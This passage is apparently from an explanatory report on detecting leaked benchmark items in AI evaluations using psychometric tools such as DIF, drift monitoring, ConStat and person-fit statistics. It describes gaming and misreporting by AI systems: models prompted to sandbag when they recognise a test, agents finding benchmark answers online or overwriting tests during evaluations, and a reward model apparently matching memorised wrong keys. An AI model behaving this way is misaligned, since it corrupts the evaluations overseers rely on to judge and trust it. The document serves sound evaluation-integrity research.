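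### DIF that remains after better matching

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used a much larger collection of models and allowed for many abilities at once, up to 128 on some benchmarks. They compared five model families, including Qwen and Llama, on five benchmarks and still found differences between families on particular items. They then split the models into two halves, keeping each owner's models in the same half. Of the fifth of items with the most DIF in one half, 32–39% were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance.

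When Zheng and Yang scored the models using only the half of the items with the least DIF, the overall rankings changed little. Models with similar scores were more likely to change places. On four of the five benchmarks, 31–47% of pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other switched order, compared with 11–25% when the items were random sets of the same size and similar difficulty. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, removing the items with the most DIF made no more difference than choosing items at random. No family benefited consistently across benchmarks.

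Differences between model families don't explain all of the reversals, since pairs from the same family also changed places more often than with random items. Adjusting for ability in a different way reduced the excess from 17–29 percentage points to 8–23, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Another method puts two sets of results on one scale using anchor items, which analysts assume to be unchanged, rather than comparing total scores. Dhar and colleagues did this for translated benchmarks. For each language, they used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranking as anchors, then tested whether the remaining items were unexpectedly hard or easy compared with English. On average, 48% of the tested maths items and 32% of the tested knowledge items had shifted. These figures overstate the share of shifted items in the whole benchmark because the tests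 left out the most stable quarter.

### DIF does not name its cause

The online tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* describes DIF as necessary but not sufficient for an item to be biased. An item can favour one group because that group is better at a skill the test is supposed to measure.

To look for causes of DIF, Maeda and Lu trained a language model to predict it from the wording of school-exam questions. The model explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on which groups of students they compared. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to small topics that the exam was meant to cover. They suggest this is why expert reviews of flagged questions so often produce confusing results.

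Zheng and Yang found something similar with language models. They paired 250 high-DIF items with similar items that did not have high DIF, and had two AI annotators describe each item's content without telling them which items had high DIF. None of the ten yes-or-no content features they checked, such as whether an item involved space or time, reliably distinguished the two groups. The annotators may have missed something subtler, but this was a stricter test than asking experts to explain items they already know were flagged.

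A leak is therefore only one possible reason for an item to favour later models. Their developers may have trained them on similar questions, or the item may need a skill that has improved faster than others, such as reading diagrams. The checks from the partial-input studies can help distinguish these explanations, particularly rewriting the item so that the old answer is wrong.

### Using DIF to look for leaks is still a proposal

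Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* lists both contamination and DIF among the main threats to the validity of AI evaluations. However, no published study seems to use DIF to compare models trained before and after a benchmark's release, so the comparison worked out above is a proposal that still needs testing.

Some parts of a differential item functioning analysis for AI models already exist. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a contamination test that estimates each item's difficulty from models that are older than the benchmark or have verifiably clean training data. Such models could serve as the reference group. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) used the training cut-offs of GPT models as a natural experiment. They found strong evidence of contamination in how success on programming and maths problems varied with the problems' release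 dates and how often they appeared on GitHub. However, they did not match models on ability.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated item difficulties separately from 99 early models and 606 recent ones. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83. Measurement error alone would have lowered the correlation only to 0.97, so some items had changed in relative difficulty. But the early models, which included Llama 2, also came out after MMLU, so a leak could have affected both groups.

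Using item response theory (IRT), Balepur and colleagues found that items available online were easier and discriminated less between strong and weak test-takers. A leak would have this effect, but easy questions may also be more likely to appear online in the first place.

### Finding enough comparable models

Anyone who tries the proposal will have trouble finding models of equal ability, because those trained before publication are older and usually weaker. If a stratum contains only later models, A and B are both zero, so the stratum adds nothing to either sum in the Mantel–Haenszel formula. A collection of hundreds of models can therefore provide very few useful comparisons. Logistic regression will still produce an answer, but only by extending its curve into a range where one group has no members. This is why Zeinfeld and colleagues removed students outside the chatbots' range before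 running the regression.

There may also be too few models overall. Maeda and Lu say DIF analysis needs at least hundreds of people in each group. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues simulated answers from models with known properties under 18,000 conditions, then tried to recover those properties with IRT. The methods that can handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable results for single items when there were few models or when their abilities were unusually distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) reports that recovery was poor with 30 test-takers. Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers simulate data from their own fitted model to check whether their analysis can recover the right values.

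Adding more versions of the same model does not solve the problem, because those versions may all share the same leaked answers. Zheng and Yang limited this by keeping only one model per owner and family when they compared rankings. Someone looking for a leak could go further and count all models built on the same base model as one test-taker.

### When most of the test has leaked

DIF works best when only a few items have leaked, because the rest score has to be a fair measure of ability. For example, suppose a later model can solve half of a 100-item benchmark without memorising any answers, and all the items are equally hard. If it has memorised 10 items, it will score 10 + 45 = 55, and DIF will match it with earlier models that score 55 without memorising. If it has memorised 60, it will score 60 + 20 = 80, and DIF will match it with much stronger models.

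| Items memorised | Matched with earlier models scoring | Later model's advantage on leaked items | Later model's advantage on clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | +45 points | −5 points |
| 60 | 80% | +20 points | −30 points |

If 10 of the 100 items have leaked, those items stand out clearly. If 60 have leaked, the clean items show the larger differences and appear to be biased against later models. If a later model had memorised all 100, it would be matched only with earlier models that had perfect scores, and there would be no DIF.

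Analysts often try to repair the matching score by purification, which means removing the flagged items from it and repeating the analysis. Zheng and Yang did this three times. Purification helps when most items are clean, but with 60 leaked items it could make the score worse, because it would first remove the clean items with the largest differences. A safer approach is to match the models on unpublished anchor items that measure the same ability.

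## When does a question that has become easier point to a leak?

A DIF analysis compares groups of test-takers on the same item. Exam boards also compare each item with its own past results to find item drift, which is a change in difficulty or discrimination that a change in test-takers' ability does not explain. Drift alone does not prove a leak. Zara (2006), in *Defining Item Compromise*, a conference paper from the testing company Pearson VUE, sets two conditions for calling an item compromised. First, there must be evidence that the item's performance has changed over a defined period, generally by becoming easier. Second, it must be reasonable to believe that the change happened because the content had spread beyond its permitted use, for instance to an unauthorised study guide, or because too many test-takers had seen it.

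Wide exposure alone doesn't show that an item has leaked. Zara notes that a testing programme could give an item to hundreds of thousands of candidates without compromising it, or compromise it by giving it once to the wrong candidate. An item can also become easier without leaking, because more people have learned about its subject. Zara's example is an item about HIV, which far more people knew about in 2006 than in 1983.

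Zara uses a separate term, test compromise, for cases where compromised items inflate people's scores. One leaked item out of 100 adds at most one point to a percentage score, so a test can remain sound with one compromised item.

### The GRE leak

In August 2002, ETS announced that questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, had leaked in East Asia. The computer version ran six days a week and reused its questions. Test-takers memorised questions and posted them on Chinese and Korean-language websites, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002). Average verbal scores rose by 100 points in China and 50 in Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. ETS looked at score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, according to CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*.

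The case meets both of Zara's conditions. If the exam had become easier for everyone, scores elsewhere should have risen too. Better English teaching in East Asia could also have raised the averages, but graduate deans had complained that some applicants' English was much weaker than expected from their scores. The websites were direct evidence that the questions had spread, and the rise was large enough for this to count as a test compromise. The public evidence is weakest on timing, because ETS would not say when the answers went online or when it noticed the rise.

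ETS suspended the computer test in the affected places and went back to single-use paper versions, according to its statement in CERNET's *中国GRE考试转为笔试及考试暂停通知* (2002). An ETS vice-president told The Dartmouth, "If there's no unfair advantage, the average stays the same." That is a reasonable guide when an average jumps by 100 points in a short time, but smaller changes can also come from a change in who takes the test.

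### Allowing for real improvement

The simplest way to monitor an item is to track the proportion of test-takers who get it right in each period. Zara considers this promising for large, stable programmes. Chen, Lee and Li (2020), in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, advise against relying on it, because the proportion rises whenever a more able group takes the test.

Analysts can allow for this by estimating the new group's ability from anchor items. They then recalibrate the suspect item by finding the difficulty that would produce its new results at that ability.

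Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 1, and that the average ability of test-takers rises from 0 to 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat everyone as having the average ability. The two-parameter formula then gives:

- Expected before: 1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.27
- Expected now: 1 / (1 + exp(0)) = 0.50

If 80% of the new group get the item right, we would expect 23 points of the 53-point rise from better test-takers, and the other 30 are unexplained. To find the difficulty b that fits this result, we solve ln(0.80/0.20) = 1 − b. The left side is 1.39, so b = −0.39. The item has become 1.39 units easier, even after accounting for the improvement in ability.

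The same numbers can be used to estimate how far a leak would have to spread to explain the change. If a share m of the test-takers know the answer in advance and the rest succeed half the time, the success rate is 0.5 + 0.5m. For this to equal 0.80, m must be 0.6, so three in five test-takers would need to have seen the item. If investigators find a leak only on a forum with a dozen members, they should look for another cause. *Investigating the Impact of Item Parameter Drift for Item Response Theory Models* mentions a common one, a change in the school curriculum.

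### Raising an alarm

Some exams run so often that their owners have a steady stream of results to watch. One English test ran 498 times in six years, according to Chen and colleagues. Checking each result separately works badly, because a slow leak may never produce a single alarming result. The CUSUM method, short for cumulative sum, adds up small surprises instead. After each sitting, the analyst works out how many standard errors the result is above expectation, z, subtracts a small allowance, k, and updates a running total that cannot fall below zero:

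new total = max(0, old total + z − k)

The alarm goes off when the total passes a chosen threshold. Suppose k is 0.5, the threshold is 4, and six sittings give z values of 0.3, −0.6, 1.5, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.9. The total after each sitting is 0, 0, 1.0, 2.3, 3.0 and 4.4, so the alarm goes off at the sixth sitting, although no single result was two standard errors above expectation.

Chen and colleagues look at the whole item pool at once. Their method estimates the probability that each item has changed, then flags as few items as possible while keeping the expected share of changed items among the rest at or below a limit, such as 1%. Suppose five items have probabilities of 90%, 30%, 2%, 1% and 0%. Flagging only the first leaves four items with an average of about 8%, which is too high. Flagging the second as well brings the average down to 1%. The second item has probably not changed, which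 is one reason test developers review flagged items before deciding whether to remove them.

Leaks also spread at different speeds. A question on a popular website may reach most candidates within days, while one that friends pass around may take weeks. Liu, Han and Li (2019), in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, model both with a curve for the share of wrong answers on day t:

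π(t) = π₀ × (1 − exp(−exp(βt + α)))

Here π₀ is the share of wrong answers before the leak, while α and β set when the share falls and how fast. A β significantly below zero means the share of wrong answers is falling, so the method flags the item. Examiners can also use the fitted curve to estimate when the leak began and decide whose scores to recheck.

Liu and colleagues designed this method for adaptive tests, in which a computer chooses questions to suit each test-taker's ability. Stronger test-takers get harder questions, so the success rate on any one question should stay roughly constant, at about 50% if nobody guesses and 68% if even the weakest test-takers have a 25% chance of guessing correctly. A rise is therefore more suspicious than in a test that gives everyone the same questions.

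Exam programmes don't treat every change in an item's difficulty as a sign of a leak. *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations* describes a rule for items that several hundred candidates have taken. If an item's difficulty shifts moderately in the same direction in two successive item pools, the programme averages the two new estimates and keeps the item. If the shift is large, it removes the item at once. This rule is sensible when the cause is innocent, but if a leak caused a moderate shift, re-rating the item as easier gives honest candidates less credit for answering it correctly.

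### Why drift is harder to interpret for AI models

AI benchmarks don't have a steady stream of similar test-takers. New models arrive at irregular intervals and may be much more capable than the last ones. *The Moving Target (2026)* made 40 comparisons between adjacent generations of open chat models on trust benchmarks and found an average change of 8 percentage points, with nearly half of the changes downward. Single items can change a lot even when the average barely moves. *Beyond the Mean (2026)* points out that a two-point gain may combine improvement on some items with deterioration on others. It is therefore not unusual for one item to become easier for a new model.

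Anchors could in principle separate general improvement from changes in single items. Federiakin suggests using the tasks that two versions of a public leaderboard share to put both on one scale. *Growing Pains* goes further and uses 100 fixed anchor questions per dataset, which predicted the full scores of more than 400 models to within two or three points. Anchors like these are useful for comparing models cheaply, but public anchors may leak along with everything else. If they do, the analyst will overestimate the new models' ability and underestimate the drift. In the worked example, where true ability is 1 and 80% get the item right, the results would be:

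| State of the anchors | Estimated ability | Expected success | Apparent shift in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.39 |
| Partly leaked | 2.00 | 0.73 | −0.39 |
| Leaked as badly as the item | 2.39 | 0.80 | 0 |

In the last row, the leak has disappeared from the analysis and looks like progress.

Targeted training can cause the opposite error, in which a question seems to have leaked but hasn't. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) list routine training, deliberate fine-tuning and incidental exposure to test data as reasons benchmark scores shift. Training on similar questions, which is like changing the curriculum before an exam, can raise a model's score by as much as the 20 points seen in Brown and colleagues' VSI-Bench experiment.

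Zara's second condition is also less helpful here, because nearly every item in a public benchmark could have entered training data. An investigator needs a way to show that a model benefits from having seen a particular item.

### Comparing old questions with fresh ones

Researchers can give a model another version of the same question and see whether it does equally well. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, built a statistical test on this idea. They define contamination by its effect. A model is contaminated if it does significantly better on a benchmark than its result on a similar reference benchmark would predict. The test works as follows:

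1. Choose a reference benchmark, such as a reworded version of the original.
2. Run a set of other models on both benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20, plus a program that guessed at random.
3. Rank the models' scores on each benchmark and pair the scores that have the same rank. Draw a smooth curve through the pairs, which shows what score on the original corresponds to any score on the reference.
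4. Run the suspect model on the reference benchmark and read its expected score on the original from the curve.
5. Subtract the expected score from the actual one, then repeat the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions to see whether luck could explain the gap.

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds on the curve to 37% on the original. It actually scores 72% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Comparing 72% directly with 60% would have suggested only 12 points, because that comparison doesn't adjust for any difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks, as the curve does.

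The choice of reference benchmark helps to distinguish a leak from targeted training. Dekoninck and colleagues describe three options, and their definitions suggest what each should show:

| Reference benchmark | Model memorised the exact wording | Model memorised the questions and answers | Model trained on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same questions, reworded | Gap | Little or no gap | Little or no gap |
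| New questions of the same kind | Gap | Gap | Little or no gap |
| A different benchmark for the same ability | Gap | Gap | Possible gap |

ConStat was tested on two small models that had been deliberately contaminated in many different ways. It detected 98% of the cases in which the inflated score did not carry over to new questions, compared with 71% for the best rival method. When the inflated score did not carry over even to reworded questions, ConStat detected 89% of cases and the best rival 85%. ConStat also found signs of heavy contamination in several popular models of the time, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 (70B).

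ConStat has a weakness similar to that of leaked anchors. If all the comparison models have seen the original benchmark, inflated scores will look normal against the curve. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that contaminated comparison models make the test less likely to flag a model. ConStat also tests a benchmark as a whole, so it does not identify which items leaked. In Zara's terms, it tests for inflated scores without establishing how they arose. A developer who trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score could produce an inflated score without any item reaching the training data.

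### Rewording can change answers without a leak

Treating every new mistake on a reworded item as a sign of memorisation would oversimplify the test. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Its tool, BenchDrift, uses one language model to reword problems without changing the answer and a second to check the result. Rewording made some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct. If models were only losing memorised answers, we would not expect so many gains.

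Microsoft's Phi-4 correctly answered 93.4% of the school maths problems in GSM8K in their original wording. It answered 38.2% correctly in every wording and 99.2% correctly in at least one. The gap between these two measures averaged 74.7 percentage points across all models and benchmarks.

These figures make the models look more erratic than they are, because the worst case counts a problem as wrong after a single mistake. A model that gets each of 20 versions right 95% of the time, independently, will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The best case is too high because it counts lucky guesses. Thakur and colleagues also stress that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, but a model that starts at 93% can gain at most seven percentage points.

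The results for single types of rewording are more useful. Changing the whitespace turned 11.7% of correct answers into incorrect ones, while splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9%. The most damaging types were largely the same across models, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the rewording itself. Some rewordings may be faulty, since no human checked them. In one example, Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information to work out the total thickness of four books. Thakur and colleagues print only part of this rewording, which contains questions but no measurements. Phi-4's reply was correct if the rest of the rewording also omits them.

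The study has no set of unpublished problems for comparison, so it can't show how many of the losses came from memorisation. But its results show why ConStat needs other models for comparison. If a rewording makes a problem harder for every model, ConStat's curve accounts for that, and only an unusually large drop for one model counts against it. To test a single item, an investigator could similarly use several rewordings and compare the suspect model's losses with those of models that cannot have seen the item. One rewording is not enough, because in Thakur and colleagues' data a single rewording revealed only 30% of the problems on which a model's answer could change, while ten revealed 93%.

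### Answers that models find during the test

An item can also become easier for an unchanged model if someone posts the answer online and the model has web access. Turning off web access is not an option for benchmarks that test web research, such as BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online. On BrowseComp, the intended evidence is the original web pages, and the shortcut is a page that reveals the benchmark's answer.

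When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, an improved detection system flagged 11 BrowseComp questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran the 11 questions. The agents still got eight right, and the corrected score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Rerunning the questions is a good way to measure the leaks' effect on the score, because marking all 11 answers wrong would have exaggerated it.

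Agents have also looked up solutions during tests of hacking and programming. NIST, the US standards agency, searched the logs from its own evaluations and found that agents had succeeded this way in at least 0.3% of the logs for CyBench, a hacking test, and 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. On CyBench, it found three cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other models. *Every Model Cheats (2026)* cites a much higher figure of 3.4% from a later audit, but that is a share of successful CyBench attempts only and includes cases where the agent overwrote the tests.

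The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report (2026)*, from the AI company Poolside, reports that agents could take shortcuts on all four agent benchmarks the company used. They could search the web for reference solutions or find them in the saved history of the code they were supposed to fix. Poolside removed the history and reran the tests.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed one agent, Tongyi Deep Research, step by step through six sets of medical questions. They recorded when the agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer, and compared its provisional answers before and after. The second column combines their counts of questions for which the agent opened such a page at least once.

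| Benchmark | Questions where the agent found the answer | Provisional answers right before | Right one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24% | 19% | 79% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 8% | 18% | 82% |
| Medbullets | 3% | 0% | 80% |
| MedQA | 3% | 8% | 90% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 1% | 8% | 48% |

The agent clearly used the answers it found, but the jumps overstate how much it needed them. Wang and colleagues counted a step with no provisional answer as wrong, and the agent might eventually have solved many of these questions without them.

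Wang and colleagues conclude that finding benchmark material online can inflate scores by up to 4%. That figure appears to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches returned no suspicious pages. The two scores cover different sets of questions, and a score on 77 questions could easily vary by four points by chance. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points. On MedXpertQA, web access raised the score by 12 points, from 28% to 41%, but the agent found explicit answers to only 1% of the questions, so most of the gain must have come from something else, probably ordinary research.

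NIST reports that in an earlier study by the company Scale AI, models' performance fell by about 15% when researchers blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. But according to *Every Model Cheats*, search agents found the correct answers online for only about 3% of questions in what seems to be the same study. The 15% drop was therefore probably measured on the affected questions, not the whole benchmark.

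Zara distinguishes between item compromise and test compromise. When Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 MedQA questions, it visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. Yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaked pages can have added very little to its score.

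## Can a model's pattern of answers show that it knew the questions?

Examiners who suspect a leak also check individual test-takers' rows in the response matrix for signs of preknowledge, which means knowing particular items before the test. Someone who has memorised a few leaked answers may get hard questions right while missing much easier ones, which honest test-takers rarely do.

### Person fit

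Person fit is how well one test-taker's pattern of answers matches what their estimated ability predicts. A common measure, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood of the whole pattern, l. This adds up ln P for each item the test-taker got right and ln(1 − P) for each one they got wrong, where P is the chance of a right answer at their estimated ability. The analyst compares l with its expected value, E, and divides by its standard deviation, SD:

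l_z = (l − E) / SD

A strongly negative value means that the pattern is unlikely for someone of that ability. Suppose two models each answer three of six items correctly. The items all have the same discrimination, so the models get the same ability estimate and the same predictions:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a right answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
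| First model | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Second model | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |

Here E is −3.00 and SD is 1.25. The first model's l is −1.68, so its l_z is 1.1. The second model's l is −7.05, so its l_z is −3.2, which is very unusual.

A leak of items 5 and 6 would explain the second model's answers, but so would extra training in the subject of those two items, or wrong answer keys for items 2 and 3. The l_z statistic can't distinguish between these explanations. It also misses some leaks. If only the easiest items leak, a model that has memorised them would have answered them correctly anyway. If every item leaks, the model answers them all correctly, as we would expect from a model of very high ability.

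### Models told to be careful

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person fit on language models to detect sandbagging rather than memorised answers. In their study, sandbagging means a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. They used 196 requests from HarmBench, where a refusal counts as a right answer. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, they told models that this was an evaluation and to be as cautious as possible. Some models followed this instruction on every item, some only in the category of harm where they were weakest, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared.

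The researchers flagged a run if its l_z was −0.87 or lower, a cut-off that also flags 10% of 171 ordinary models. Setting the cut-off from real models was sensible, because the 10% cut-off would be −1.28 if l_z followed a standard normal distribution, as analysts often assume.

| Where the model became more cautious | Runs | Flagged by person fit |
|---|---|---|
| Its weakest category of harm | 31 | 90% |
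| Requests with a trigger phrase | 30 | 97% |
| Every request | 31 | 35% |

A model that becomes more cautious about everything looks like an ordinary model that is strict about refusing. To detect this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from 40 items and compared the result with an earlier estimate. Uniform caution raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 units, while selective caution raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. The comparison caught 84% of the uniform runs, and combining it with the first test caught 94–97% of each kind. However, the comparison needs an estimate from when the model was behaving normally, and it can't tell sandbagging from a genuine change in the model.

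Even with its strong results for selective caution, person fit would produce many false alarms in practice. If five models in 100 were sandbagging selectively, it would correctly flag about five models and wrongly flag about ten. The researchers also acknowledge that a model told to change its behaviour may be easier to catch than one trained to do so.

A partial leak should resemble selective caution, because it changes the results on only some items. A leak of the whole benchmark should resemble uniform caution, and person fit would probably not detect it. These are only analogies, because the study included no models with known leaks.

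Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also compared models' results item by item, without relying on an ability estimate. They collected new answers from 16 online model services, using 500 items for each, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models by matching these to stored answers from known models. Their comparison of one service's results over time is less convincing. Its TruthfulQA results changed on 34% of the items within two months, which they contrast with an expected 2%. But in their repeated tests, the typical service's results changed on 25% of TruthfulQA items, because the scoring method is sensitive to small differences in wording. Anyone using stored answers to look for new memorisation would first have to measure how much a model's results vary when nothing has changed.

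### When the suspect questions are known

Person fit looks for any unusual pattern. An investigator who knows which items have leaked can look for something more specific, which is whether a test-taker does better on those items than on secure ones after allowing for their difficulty. Sinharay (2017), in *Detection of Item Preknowledge Using Likelihood Ratio Test and Score Test*, proposed a way to test this, now usually called the signed likelihood-ratio statistic. It works as follows:

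1. Estimate the test-taker's ability from the secure items, θ₁.
2. Estimate it again from the suspect items, θ₂.
3. Estimate it a third time from all the items together, θ.
4. Calculate how much better two separate abilities explain the answers than one does: Λ = 2[l₁(θ₁) + l₂(θ₂) − l(θ)]. Here l₁, l₂ and l are the log-likelihoods of the answers to the secure items, the suspect items and all the items.
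5. Take the square root of Λ, and make it negative if θ₂ is lower than θ₁. The result is the statistic, L.

If the test-taker has no preknowledge and the test is long enough, L approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 1.64 about 5% of the time.

Suppose the New England item is one of 20 suspect items, and the benchmark has 20 secure ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, every item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so the estimated ability is just the log-odds of the model's success rate. A model's results are:

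| Items | Right answers | Estimated ability | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 10 of 20 | 0.00 | −13.86 |
| Suspect | 16 of 20 | 1.39 | −10.01 |
| All | 26 of 40 | 0.62 | −25.90 |

Λ = 2 × (−13.86 − 10.01 + 25.90) = 4.06, and L is about 2.0. An honest test-taker would get a value this high about 2% of the time. This is suggestive if the investigator already had a reason to suspect this model. But if the investigator tested 192 honest models, about four would get a value this high by chance.

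In Sinharay's simulations, the false-alarm rate was close to the intended rate, and the test caught more cheating than an existing statistic. *Documentation for the ScoreDiff R Function* (Sinharay, 2019) provides software for the calculation and an example with simulated results for 1,644 test-takers, in which 61 of 170 items are suspect. One test-taker has an estimated ability of 2.57 on the suspect items and 1.46 on the others, but L is only 1.47, which is too low for a flag. This is probably because very able test-takers get nearly everything right, so one or two mistakes can change their estimated ability a lot. Strong AI models would have the same problem on an easy benchmark.

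As with ConStat's comparison models, the test-takers used to estimate item difficulties must not have seen the suspect items, or high scores on those items will look normal.

### When the list of leaked questions is wrong

Dmitry Belov proposed another method, the posterior shift statistic, which measures how far the estimated distribution of a test-taker's ability moves between the two sets of items. *Which Statistic Should Be Used to Detect Item Preknowledge* notes that Belov's statistic did better on average than seven others when the leaked items were known. Sinharay's statistic has the advantage of a known distribution among honest test-takers, so an examiner can choose the false-alarm rate in advance.

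The accuracy of the list of leaked items may matter more than the choice of statistic. Belov compared the eight statistics in simulations for the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the entrance exam for American law schools, varying the type of test, the abilities of the cheaters and the accuracy of the list. According to LSAC's *Test Security*, errors in the list did the most harm to all eight statistics, which detected less cheating as the errors increased.

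The example above shows why. Suppose the model gets 80% of leaked items and 50% of clean ones right, but the investigator has put some items in the wrong set:

| Items wrongly placed in each set | Average right, suspect set | Average right, secure set | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 16 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 5 of 20 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 of 20 | 13 | 13 | 0 |

Mistakenly swapping a quarter of the items between the suspect and secure sets halves L, because each swap puts a clean item in the suspect set and a leaked one in the secure set.

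One reason to expect such errors, given by LSAC, is that different groups of cheaters may have seen different items. This is likely for language models too, because developers collect different web pages at different times and filter them differently. A web search like BenchMarker's can find items that are online, but it can't show which of them a particular model saw in training. Developers could produce the best lists by searching their own training data.

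### What wrong options add

The statistics described so far use only whether an answer was right. *Using Item Scores and Distractors to Detect Item Compromise and Preknowledge* (Gorney, Wollack and colleagues, 2023) also uses which wrong option, or distractor, a test-taker chose. Its procedure looks for compromised items and test-takers with preknowledge at the same time, so it doesn't need a finished list of leaked items. The paper reports the procedure's rates of false alarms and correct detections in simulations and also applies it to an information technology certification exam.

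The procedure draws on a nested logit model, which has two stages. As *How Much g Is in the Distractor?* explains, an ordinary IRT formula first gives the probability that the test-taker solves the item. If they don't, a second formula gives the probability of each wrong option, which can also depend on ability. On the New England item, for example, someone with a rough idea of farming might wrongly choose late planting, but would be unlikely to choose the option that says nobody wanted to farm any more. Wrong answers can therefore make the estimate of ability more precise, which makes it easier to see when a test-taker does surprisingly well on leaked items.

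The wrong options that test takers choose can also reveal a faulty answer sheet. People who share leaked questions often have to work out the answers themselves, and everyone who memorises their answers will repeat their mistakes. A method that only counts right answers would treat each of these mistakes as evidence against preknowledge.

Shared mistakes are suspicious only if they are unlikely to happen by chance. Suppose two test-takers both get the same six four-option items wrong. If the three wrong options on each item are equally attractive, the test-takers will choose the same wrong option on all six with probability (1/3)⁶, or about 1 in 700. But if one wrong option on each item attracts 70% of those who get it wrong and the other two attract 15% each, the chance of agreeing on one item is 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.535, and the chance of agreeing on all six is about 1 in 43. Language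 models learn from similar text and often make similar mistakes, so the second case probably fits them better.

### Questions with a wrong key

Wrong answer keys in benchmarks offer a related kind of evidence. A model that knows the subject should give a different answer from a wrong key, while one that has memorised the benchmark's answers will match it. An investigator first has to find the wrong keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for them among 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models.

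Four of the benchmarks test how well a model can judge other models' responses. Each item has a request and two to four responses, and the key is the response that is supposed to be best. In one item that Land and Bikel found, the key was a reply about business etiquette in Japan that claimed women are expected to take the lead in meetings. The alternative gave sensible advice about hierarchy and formal titles.

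They used the four-parameter IRT model, which adds a ceiling, d, to the guessing floor:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The ceiling is the chance that an extremely strong model agrees with the answer key. It should be close to 1 for a sound item but may be close to 0 for an item with a wrong key, in which case agreement falls as ability rises. For example, with c = 0.5, d = 0.05, a = 1.5 and b = 0, a weak model (θ = −2) agrees with the key 48% of the time and a strong model (θ = 2) only 7% of the time.

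Ranking items by their estimated ceilings doesn't work well, because most of the estimates are almost exactly 1 and the fitting procedure sometimes finds a poor solution. Land and Bikel therefore estimated the models' abilities first, using only items on which stronger models tended to do better. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0. They flagged an item if the ceiling of 0 fit the models' answers better.

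This method flagged 874 items. Of the 200 with the strongest evidence, 95% had wrong keys, not counting items that were too subjective to have one right answer. Of all the flagged items, 81% had wrong keys or were subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Some of the errors came from automatic rules for choosing the key, and others were copied from older benchmarks. Much simpler methods also did well. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key was 91.5% accurate for its top 200 items.

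These figures depend on GPT-5.4, which decided whether each key was wrong by weighing the judgments of several strong models. It may share their mistakes, which matters because the method selects items on which strong models disagree with the key. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out mistakes that all strong models share. The method also needs a fairly large number of models. Accuracy for the top 100 items was 98% with all 114 and 97% with 57, but it fell to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

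### The model that agreed with the wrong keys

Six of the 114 models were reward models, which developers train to score responses and then use to train other models. On the benchmarks about judging responses, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the answer keys flagged as wrong, while the other reward models agreed with 38%. Skywork-Reward's rate is above what blind guessing would produce, which is 50% with two responses and 25% with four.

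This is stronger evidence than a high score on ordinary items, because a model that knows the subject should agree with a wrong key less often. If Skywork's model differed from the others only in what it had memorised, it would have had to memorise about 65% of these keys, the share m that solves m + (1 − m) × 0.38 = 0.78.

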